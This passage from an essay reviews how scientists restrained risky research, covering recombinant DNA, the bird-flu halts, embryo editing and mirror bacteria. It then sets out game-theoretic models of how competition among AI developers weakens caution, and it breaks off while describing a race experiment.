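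| Moderate | Organisms that might well cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, low air pressure so that air flows inwards, weakened bacteria |
| High | Organisms that could cause severe harm | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and outgoing air, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

Joining DNA from two bacteria that already swapped genes in nature usually needed only minimal containment. DNA from mammals and birds needed moderate containment and weakened bacteria, because it might hide a virus that could infect people. DNA from frogs and other cold-blooded animals seemed less likely to hide one, so scientists could generally work with it under low containment, using the safest bacteria available.

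The settlement also required moderate containment and weakened bacteria for work with animal viruses, so it allowed an experiment very like the one Berg had shelved in 1971. Scientists still had to put off copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

The participants believed that weakened bacteria, which were still under development, could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. Berg and colleagues told scientists to test the bacteria rigorously before relying on them. According to Grace, the weakened *E. coli* turned out to be hardier than its makers had thought.

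The organisers had meant to issue the recommendations in their own name because they didn't expect agreement. The participants insisted on voting and approved them overwhelmingly, though Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against. Watson had signed the letter asking for the halt but soon changed his mind about the danger.

### The federal guidelines and Cambridge

In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations. Scientists had to follow them to receive NIH money, a condition that applied to most of the field but not to private companies. At an earlier public hearing, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss pointed out that the scientists advising on the rules might seem to have a stake in them because they did recombinant DNA experiments themselves.

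On the evening of the announcement, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held his own hearing on research at Harvard and MIT. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how, in the months that followed, the city set up a review board mostly of non-scientists and threatened to ban the research completely if the board couldn't agree on acceptable rules. The board met in public twice a week that autumn, while local scientists explained their experiments and debated safety with their critics.

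In February 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that allowed the work but went beyond the federal rules by requiring a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Other cities, including Ann Arbor, Princeton and Berkeley, had similar debates. The extra rules don't seem to have driven research away from Cambridge, which became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

The NIH first loosened its guidelines substantially in December 1978 and revised them several more times by 1982. One reason was an experiment much like the one that had alarmed Pollack. NIH scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Biologists also learned that DNA moves between species in nature, so the hybrids were less novel than they had seemed.

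Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that most recombinant DNA experiments had become unregulated and that students did them in good high schools. By then, no one had traced any public health harm to the technology. The early precautions can't explain this, because the safety record stayed good after the rules were relaxed.

In 2007 Berg said that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks but had been right to be careful when they had no data. He had also defended the halt in March 1977, before he could know how it would turn out. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* quotes him as saying in a television interview that month, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do."

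### How much the biologists gave up

The 1974 letter is close to conclusive evidence that awareness of danger led its signers to stop, since they could have carried on and they published their reason for stopping before anyone knew the outcome. It is less clear how afraid they were. AI Impacts quotes Berg in 2015 as saying that the committee really believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", though nobody could say the risk was zero. He may have remembered his fears as smaller than they were, since by then he knew that the experiments were safe.

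The scientists made a small sacrifice by pausing. The full halt lasted seven months and covered only some of the experiments the new method made possible. Their money came mainly from the NIH and a few other public bodies, so those who waited risked losing credit for a discovery, but not a business. Berg and Mertz gave up more than most because they stopped years before their competitors did.

The halt also passes the fourth test, within limits. As far as anyone knows, no rival went ahead with the named experiments, so they happened later than they otherwise would have. An open letter would not have stopped the Soviet weapons programme, but that programme was only getting started. The halt barely delayed gene splicing as a whole. In April 1976, little more than a year after Asilomar, Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech to make drugs with it.

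### Were they avoiding regulation?

Critics and some of the participants have said that the scientists restrained themselves mainly to stop anyone else from restraining them. Asilomar provides good evidence for this. On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained how scientists and their universities might be liable if their experiments hurt someone. According to Grace, the talk scared the audience and encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, acknowledged that the participants did not want to leave the rules "to be set by others". They largely succeeded, because Congress never passed a law restricting the research.

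This motive explains the settlement better than it explains the halt. When Berg shelved his experiment in 1971, the pressure came from other scientists, and no regulation was in prospect. In 1974 his committee asked the NIH, a federal agency, to oversee the work. Scientists trying to keep the government out would be unlikely to do that, although the NIH was friendly to them and already funded them. Fear of an accident best explains why the biologists stopped. By the time they met to decide how to start again, they also feared lawyers and politicians.

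Self-interest may also have affected how scientists judged the risks. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that researchers tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own work had been at stake.

Critics also object to what the meeting left out. Baltimore opened it by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and the military use of gene splicing. Yi adds that the organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, who had taught Mertz's course at MIT. Signer offered to speak about eugenics and who should control research, but they did not invite him.

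Berg and Singer replied that the agenda was deliberately narrow because there was too little time and the other uses of the technology were too speculative to discuss yet. This is a fair answer about human genetic engineering, which was still a long way off, but a weaker one about weapons, since Soviet officials were already organising their programme. One of the meeting's working groups did warn about military uses and recommend a treaty against them. But the 1972 convention already banned such weapons and hadn't stopped the Soviet Union, so a longer discussion at Asilomar would probably have changed little.

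### When money entered the field

In November 1974, during the halt, Stanford applied for a patent on the methods of Cohen and Boyer, both of whom had signed the letter asking others to wait. The application broke no promise, but it looked bad. Stanford's lawyer said neither man would profit personally. Berg worried that publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety. Stanford later argued it could use its licences to make companies follow the NIH guidelines.

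Companies apparently followed the NIH guidelines, and Grace says they were stricter about it than most universities because they had more money for safety and strong incentives to comply. A well-known breach came from a San Francisco university laboratory racing to copy the insulin gene. According to Yi, a researcher there used a plasmid before the NIH had certified it, mistakenly thinking it was ready for use. Yi cites the incident as a reason to doubt that anyone effectively regulated the race. But an honest mistake with no reported harm doesn't show that the rules were failing generally.

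Grace reports Berg's view that the prospect of commercial products later made people lose interest in banning the research, and that publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public before companies get involved. Berg also wrote that most researchers in the 1970s worked in public institutions, which let them meet and speak freely.

Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* contrasts this with AI, where most scientists work for private companies and a few firms lead the field. The comparison is Quartz's own. Berg cited "economic self-interest" in 2004 to explain why a new Asilomar would fail to settle disputes over stem cells, gene therapy and modified crops, and he gave at least as much weight to religious and ethical disagreement. His point about money applies to AI companies too, because a company that pauses gives up revenue as well as scientific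 credit.

Biologists organised some later voluntary halts, and in 2025 a new Asilomar conference marked the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting. *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* (Bossu, 2025) reports that it ended without a joint statement from the participants. Bossu is hostile to much of modern biotechnology, and the lack of a statement doesn't prove that the participants couldn't agree on anything. But unlike the 1975 meeting, it produced no common set of rules.

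## Dangerous biology since 2011

Since 2011 biologists have warned about three kinds of work in their own field: making bird flu spread more easily between mammals, editing the genes of human embryos that become children, and building bacteria out of mirror-image molecules, which nobody can do yet. Scientists in all three debates cited Asilomar as a model. But the flu researchers stopped only after they had made their virus, and a Chinese scientist ignored the warnings about embryos within four years.

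### The bird-flu papers and the halt of 2012

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but by early 2012 it had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it. It hasn't caused a pandemic because it hardly ever spreads between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, separately made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The NIH helped pay for both projects.

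Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to learn whether the virus could gain this ability in nature, and which mutations health officials should watch for. Critics replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, and that a laboratory escape could start the pandemic the research was supposed to prevent.

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the American government, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to print the results without the methods. It had no power to order this, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Dual Use Research* points out that the government pays for most American science, so a researcher who ignored the board risked losing funding.

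On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the halt, which lasted a year. Meanwhile the board changed its mind after seeing revised versions of the papers, and both papers appeared in full by June. In January 2013 the researchers ended the halt, saying that it had given governments time to write safety rules. They asked colleagues in countries that had not finished their rules, including the United States, to keep waiting.

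The flu researchers' halt lasted a year, longer than the recombinant DNA halt, but they had already made their main discovery and would get the credit for it, so they gave up only follow-up experiments. Their stated reason is also weak evidence that they were afraid. In the letter announcing the halt, they defended their laboratories as safe and said they were stopping because the public feared an escape and they needed time to explain the benefits of the research. Some of them may have been more worried than they admitted. Still, the best explanation for the halt is that the danger alarmed other people, who could have blocked the researchers' papers or cut off their grants.

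### The American funding pause and what replaced it

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had several accidents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax, and it sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. A group of scientists including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called for limits on experiments that could create a pandemic virus.

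That October the White House stopped new funding for work likely to make the viruses behind flu, SARS or MERS deadlier, or easier for mammals to catch through the air. People usually call such work *gain-of-function* research, because it gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The pause affected about twenty NIH projects, and the agency later exempted roughly half of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such proposals. The reviewers examined only a few projects in the following years. Their approval of new work by Fouchier and Kawaoka became public in 2019.

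The funding pause lasted three times as long as the voluntary halt, probably because the researchers couldn't end it themselves. Some biologists had asked for the pause, but many of those doing the experiments objected. It had little effect on anyone who didn't need American funding.

A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Universities had already prepared for it when President Trump ordered officials on 5 May to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. He also cut off federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reports that Trump implied such work could have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, whose origin scientists still dispute. The White House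 missed the September deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026. It bars federal funding for experiments that have a substantial risk of making a disease agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as spreading more easily or resisting treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. Scientists first classify their own proposals, and an independent body reviews the doubtful ones. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

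The new policy does not ban privately funded work, and a ban would take a new law. Institutions that receive federal money for the life sciences must report such work, while the government only encourages everyone else to adopt similar safeguards. By this point officials were restraining the field, and the flu researchers' own worries contributed little to that restraint.

### He Jiankui and the edited embryos

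CRISPR is a tool, adapted from bacteria, for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Using it on a patient's blood cells changes only that patient. An edit to an early embryo can reach every cell of the future child, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations may inherit the edit and any mistakes.

In March 2015 Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, joined Paul Berg, David Baltimore and others in strongly discouraging anyone from trying heritable genome editing in patients while society discussed it. In October a UNESCO panel called for a halt, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *UNESCO bioethics panel calls for moratorium on human genome editing* (2015). An international summit of scientists discussed the question in Washington that December.

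A reader commenting on the AI Impacts blog credits the summit with a self-imposed moratorium, but its organisers wrote only that it would be irresponsible to proceed until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Laboratory work on embryos continued. In a 2017 report, the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions. Scientists who wanted to proceed could interpret both documents as giving them some permission.

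He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, went ahead with heritable editing. At the second summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018, he claimed that twin girls called Lulu and Nana carried edits meant to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). Their father had HIV, but clinics already had a reliable way to keep him from infecting his children. He Jiankui's data showed that the edits didn't match the natural protective mutation, and that cells within an embryo might differ from one another.

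He Jiankui knew of the objections. He had attended meetings on the ethics of gene editing, and Chinese authorities found that he had forged an ethics approval. Several American scientists had heard about his plans or about the pregnancy. Some told him that they disapproved, but none alerted the public.

In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and convicted two of his colleagues. China later made implanting gene-edited embryos a crime. Both measures came after the first gene-edited babies had been born. The work had required only a small team, an ordinary fertility clinic and published methods, so any one of a great many groups could have done the same.

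### Did the norm survive?

Restraint on producing gene-edited children has been stronger since 2018 than one might have expected. As far as anyone knows, nobody outside He Jiankui's project has produced one. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to implant edited embryos, but his government called this premature and he doesn't appear to have done it. It's hard to separate the effect of He's prison sentence from that of his colleagues' condemnation, though the prison sentence probably mattered more to anyone seriously tempted.

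Some of the restraint has also come from law. Since the end of 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from even considering trials of edited embryos, which keeps such embryos out of American clinics. The ban also makes it hard to tell how much American scientists would have restrained themselves without it.

The challenge now comes from companies. In 2025 three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were interested in editing embryos for pregnancy, according to Undark (2026). Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started Origin Genomics the same month. Origin is testing gene editors on cells from donated embryos. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Tie said that safety must come first and that she hopes to persuade Congress to lift its ban. She had been personally involved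 with He Jiankui after his release, but says he has no part in Origin.

Many leading specialists still refuse to help. According to an MIT Technology Review article reposted by cybertechmag (2025), when Manhattan Genomics approached Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, about working together, he replied, "I encourage you to stop." At least one important research group also declined to collaborate with Preventive.

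In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (2025) and two allied groups called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They cited the lack of evidence that it is safe, the small number of people who need it, and the progress of other therapies. Their concern is reasonable, but they gave up little by calling for a moratorium, because their members mostly develop treatments for people already born, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that business.

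Gene editing has improved since He Jiankui used it. Newer tools can change a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. Centrum.cz's *Vědci opravili gen v lidském embryu* describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers edited every copy of a cholesterol gene in some embryos. They also found unwanted changes elsewhere, differences between cells in the same embryo, and occasional damage to chromosomes. After a team at Columbia University reported its own results, Knoepfler (2026) asked for a temporary moratorium in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*.

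Few couples need the technique to avoid an inherited disease, because most can have several embryos tested and implant a healthy one. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor quoted in TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*, says it would help "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction". NPR interviewed one such couple, Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who want to avoid passing on a mutation that causes bowel cancer. Repeated fertility treatment had given them one healthy embryo, which they lost to a miscarriage. They have donated three affected embryos to Origin and invested in it.

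The market would be much larger if parents could choose traits such as height or intelligence. Urnov believes this is the companies' real aim, while Tie says she isn't interested in it. If Urnov is right, the temptation has been growing since 2018, and the norm has not yet faced its hardest test. So far it has kept edited embryos out of clinics, but scientists and investors now argue openly about when to allow them, which few did before He's announcement.

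### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and most of their important sugars are right-handed. Molecules that fit one form usually don't fit the other. But if every part of a cell were reversed, the parts should still fit together and the cell should work normally. Some biologists hoped to use such cells to make mirror-image drugs, which can last longer in the body because enzymes don't easily break them down.

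The viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack a mirror bacterium. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to detect it, and most existing antibiotics probably wouldn't work. It would find less food than ordinary bacteria do, but some nutrients have no handedness, so it could use them. If it escaped and thrived, it could cause lethal infections in many species.

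Chemists at Purdue University pointed out in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. Yet when about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia in February 2019 to suggest projects for the US National Science Foundation, mirror bacteria were among their favourites. One participant, John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, recalled that everybody thought the idea was cool and that the room contained no immunologist or infectious disease specialist (Ornes 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). The foundation awarded $4 million for the work, and funders in China and Europe also supported mirror biology.

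The alarm came partly from outside the field. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, was collecting information on catastrophic biological risks and in 2019 began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study them. In February 2022 Esvelt described his fears to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, but none could reassure him.

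Relman and the chemist Jack Szostak then brought together a group that tried to disprove the danger. It included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had shared the foundation's grant. She became convinced that the risk was real and was embarrassed that she hadn't thought of it first. Glass came to the same conclusion in early 2024. "The more this went on, the more I started feeling ill," he told Ornes.

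In December 2024 Adamala, Glass, Esvelt, Relman, Szostak and 33 others published their warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, in *Science* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology, which they estimated was 10 to 30 years away. Adamala most clearly gave something up, since she had won funding to pursue it. Glass's synthetic cells use ordinary molecules, though the same techniques could help someone build a mirror cell.

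### How strong is the case against mirror life?

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, argues in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that a mirror bacterium would compete badly and probably not survive. Others point out that some sugars on the surface of cells already occur in both mirror-image forms, and immune systems can recognise both. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, was at first sceptical of the danger because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after looking at how immune cells have to detect and grab an invader before antibodies can help.

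Nobody can fully settle how dangerous a mirror cell would be without building one, but researchers can test parts of the question safely. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, ran simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work against such a cell. The evidence about immunity is less certain, and the centre has proposed experiments that wouldn't bring anyone closer to a living mirror cell. For now the warning rests on a plausible argument that specialists tried and failed to refute. That seems enough to justify not building the organism, since anyone would gain so little from it.

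### What funders and official bodies have decided

Scientists have met to discuss the warning at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the US National Academies and, in September 2026, the National University of Singapore. At the 2025 Asilomar conference, participants signed an appeal not to create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it wouldn't pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and in March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks extraordinarily high.

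Funders have made firmer decisions. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders have refused to fund work leading to a mirror microbe. The American policy of July 2026 classes the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so the government now bars federal funding for work it helped to start in 2019. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, has only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

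No binding global ban exists. According to Ireland, the scientists who wrote the *Science* warning believe that nobody is now actively trying to make mirror bacteria. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, notes in its summary that some laboratories have stated this as a goal. Both may be right, since a laboratory can have a distant goal without working on it.

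Scientists disagree mainly about how early to stop. Adamala would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to mirror life would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, regards mirror life as far beyond present science. He wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they could make useful drugs more efficiently than chemists can. Refusing to build a mirror bacterium would barely affect Zhu's work today, but he would have to abandon part of his research if he gave up the ribosome.

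The time available may also be shorter than the first estimates suggested. In 2026 researchers at Adamala's university reported a synthetic cell, made from non-living parts, that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. Its molecules have the ordinary handedness. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* also cites an argument by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that much more powerful AI could considerably shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium.

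### Why some halts were easier than others

Researchers found restraint easier when they were further from their goal. Fouchier and Kawaoka already had results that could make their careers when the argument began. Embryo editing in 2015 was crude but possible, so researchers who waited left others the chance to do it first. The mirror-life researchers gave up an achievement that most of them might not have reached before retiring.

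The benefits matter too. Flu researchers could gain grants and prestige, and they believed their work would protect people. Parents and investors want embryo editing. But hardly anyone needs a living mirror bacterium, because chemists can already make many of the useful molecules without one. That could change, and in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines a future drug company promising to keep mirror organisms safely contained.

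Funders had the most influence where researchers depended on them. American officials could stop flu experiments for three years because the NIH was paying for them. Embryo-editing companies can turn to private investors, so a refusal by public funders has much less effect. Mirror life would be expensive to create, which gives funders more control, and they acted before anyone had built a business on it. But three cases can't show which condition matters most, because mirror life had all the favorable conditions at once.

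The mirror-life researchers do well on the first three of the four tests, though most of them gave up little. They recorded their fear, some of them dropped a goal they had pursued, and no lawsuit or public outcry explains why. The flu halt fails mainly on the third test. Doudna and her colleagues acted out of real concern, but few of them had been planning to edit babies, and He Jiankui produced the first edited babies anyway. It is uncertain whether their warning kept others from following him sooner.

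Nobody can apply the fourth test to mirror life until someone can build it. Kalra and colleagues expect that some scientists may still try to build it because they reject the warnings, trust their containment or want a weapon. They argue that an agreement has to include China, and that the United States should commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects another country of doing so. A mirror organism would threaten its makers too, as igniting the atmosphere would have, so only people who doubt the warning have a reason to race to build one.

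## Models of how a race weakens caution

A living mirror bacterium would have little benefit for its makers, so biologists could give it up without worrying much about who else might build one. An atomic bomb or a very powerful AI offers far more to whoever has it first. A developer can fear such a technology and want everyone to slow down, but still hurry to build it. Game theorists have modelled this behaviour, mostly for AI, but a small example is enough to show how it works.

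### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers are competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, and each can be careful or hurry. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first. If only one hurries, it finishes first 80 per cent of the time. A careful winner causes a disaster 10 per cent of the time, and a hurried winner 30 per cent. Each developer values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster, which ruins both, at 0.

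The outcome depends on how much each developer would mind the other winning safely. If a developer considers its rival's safe win as bad as a disaster, both are worth 0 to it. Two careful developers can then each expect 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, while one that hurries while the other stays careful can expect 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The table gives every combination and repeats the calculation for a developer that values its rival's safe win at 0.8.

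| This developer | Its rival | Expected value if the rival's safe win is worth 0 | Expected value if it is worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Hurries | Careful | 0.56 | 0.704 |
| Careful | Hurries | 0.18 | 0.628 |
| Hurries | Hurries | 0.35 | 0.63 |

If a developer gets nothing when its rival wins, it does better by hurrying, whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore hurry and get 0.35 each, although they would have got 0.45 each if neither had hurried, and the chance of disaster rises from 10 to 30 per cent. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

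Both developers are still aware of the danger. If one hurries while the other does not, it raises the chance of disaster from 10 to 26 per cent but cuts the chance that its rival wins safely from 45 to 18 per cent. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, hurrying lowers its total chance of a bad outcome from 55 to 44 per cent, which gives it a reason to hurry despite the danger.

When the rival's safe win is worth 0.8, being careful is the best reply to a careful rival, and hurrying is only just the best reply to a rival that hurries. Mutual care and mutual hurry are therefore both *equilibria*, meaning neither developer can gain by changing its choice alone. Mutual care is the better of the two, but reaching it takes some trust. At 0.8, being careful is the better choice if the rival has even a 2 per cent chance of being careful. At 0.6 that chance must be at least about 46 per cent,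 and below about 0.41 hurrying is better even if the rival is certain to be careful.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, links the prisoner's dilemma to a common defence of AI development, "if we don't build it, then they will", but rejects the comparison between the dilemma and the AI race. In the post's example, the dispute depends on whether a rival's safe win would be about as bad as a disaster.

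### The model of 2013

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

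A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. The two columns of the table above use enmities of 1 and 0.2. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when μ is small.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting someone else win. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. The team stops cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, so *se*/μ = 1/*n* and *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ/(*en*) is more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

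With two teams, full enmity and a μ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it rises to 80 per cent. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero for two teams and to 60 per cent for five. But extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

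Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information generally increases the danger. For two teams with full enmity and a μ of 2, their formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows any team's capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both know both. Information adds risk because a leader who can see a rival close behind has a strong reason to drop precautions.

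But even the ignorant teams in this model have accurate beliefs about the range of capabilities their rivals might have, and real developers may not.

### The unilateralist's curse

Having more developers can be dangerous even when none of them wants to beat the others. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered people who all care about the common good and can each take some risky step alone. If each follows their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best for everyone.

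Suppose that five developers could each release a technology, and that each independently has a 10 per cent chance of deciding to. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. With ten developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65 per cent. If the developers discuss the danger and influence one another, that chance could be much closer to 10 per cent.

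The developer who goes ahead is likely to be the one who most underestimates the harm. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may have overpaid, since every other bidder valued the item less. He Jiankui's creation of gene-edited babies fits the pattern fairly well, because leading scientists had strongly discouraged such an attempt, but it took only one team that disagreed for it to happen.

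Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position would give the group's judgement more weight than their own. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that even they concede the historical record doesn't clearly support the principle. The objection is good for most inventions, because society can usually correct a mistake, but weaker for something like a mirror bacterium, which nobody could recall after it escaped.

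### Does a bigger disaster slow the race?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a large danger won't make rivals stop once a race is under way. In his model, the first developer to deploy a powerful AI pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the AI is safe, which has probability π. If it isn't safe, both developers suffer a loss *D*. In the simplest case, the follower gets none of the prize. The leader therefore expects π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the follower expects −(1 − π)*D*. The expected loss from disaster is the same for both, so it cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever π*V* is more than *I*, however large *D* is.

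Suppose π is 0.7, *I* is 7 and *D* is 100. A developer will deploy for any prize above 10, but it should expect a loss if the prize is below about 53. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If *D* doubles to 200, the lower limit stays at 10 and the upper limit rises to about 96.

Fear can even speed up the race. If a developer believes that its AI would be safer than its rival's, it places extra value on leading, equal to *D* multiplied by the difference in safety. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and thinks the heads of several AI companies reason this way. The premium grows with the size of the disaster, so the most frightened developer may have the strongest reason to hurry. Both rivals can believe that their own AI would be safer, although at least one of them must be wrong.

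The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one developer holds back, the other will deploy at the same moment with the same chance of disaster, so waiting protects nobody. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) studies developers who have not yet started racing. According to Tan, it finds that mutual restraint can become stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, 2026) also finds that adding existential risk to this kind of game could create conditions for cooperation.

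*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms that continually adjust their speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it can happen only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. If racing together would raise both firms' profits by 4 per cent a year, and safety research moves at half their top speed, the firms are jointly better off keeping pace with safety research once racing carries more than about a 2 per cent chance of disaster a year.

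Each firm may still want to race while the other paces, so the outcome that is better for both isn't always stable. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At moderate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, much as in the worked example, and at high risk only pacing is. A greater danger can therefore slow a race if each firm expects its own caution to affect what the other does.

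Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, teams choose their precautions only once and can't respond to a rival's move, which is why its finding about information seems to contradict this one. The 1963 test ban was closer to Fudenberg and Koh's game, since each government could detect a large test in the atmosphere and resume its own tests.

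### What one developer can achieve alone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up three AI companies. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months if the companies race, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A common rule on how much computing power each company puts into research lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to about 4 per cent.

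In Gan's model, companies race because each wants the prize for being first and bears only part of the danger it creates. If the prize is removed first, that step closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between the two catastrophe figures. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. Auditing the companies' safety work doesn't slow them if they can still choose their own speed.

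These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the companies' sensitivity to the prize so that they would race at that speed. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent instead, removing the prize first closes 69 per cent of the gap. The conclusion that one company's restraint achieves less than a common rule is more believable than any particular figure.

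### An experimental race

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had more than 300 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose a safe or an unsafe step. An unsafe step moved the player one and a half times as far as a safe one and paid more, but it also added to the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

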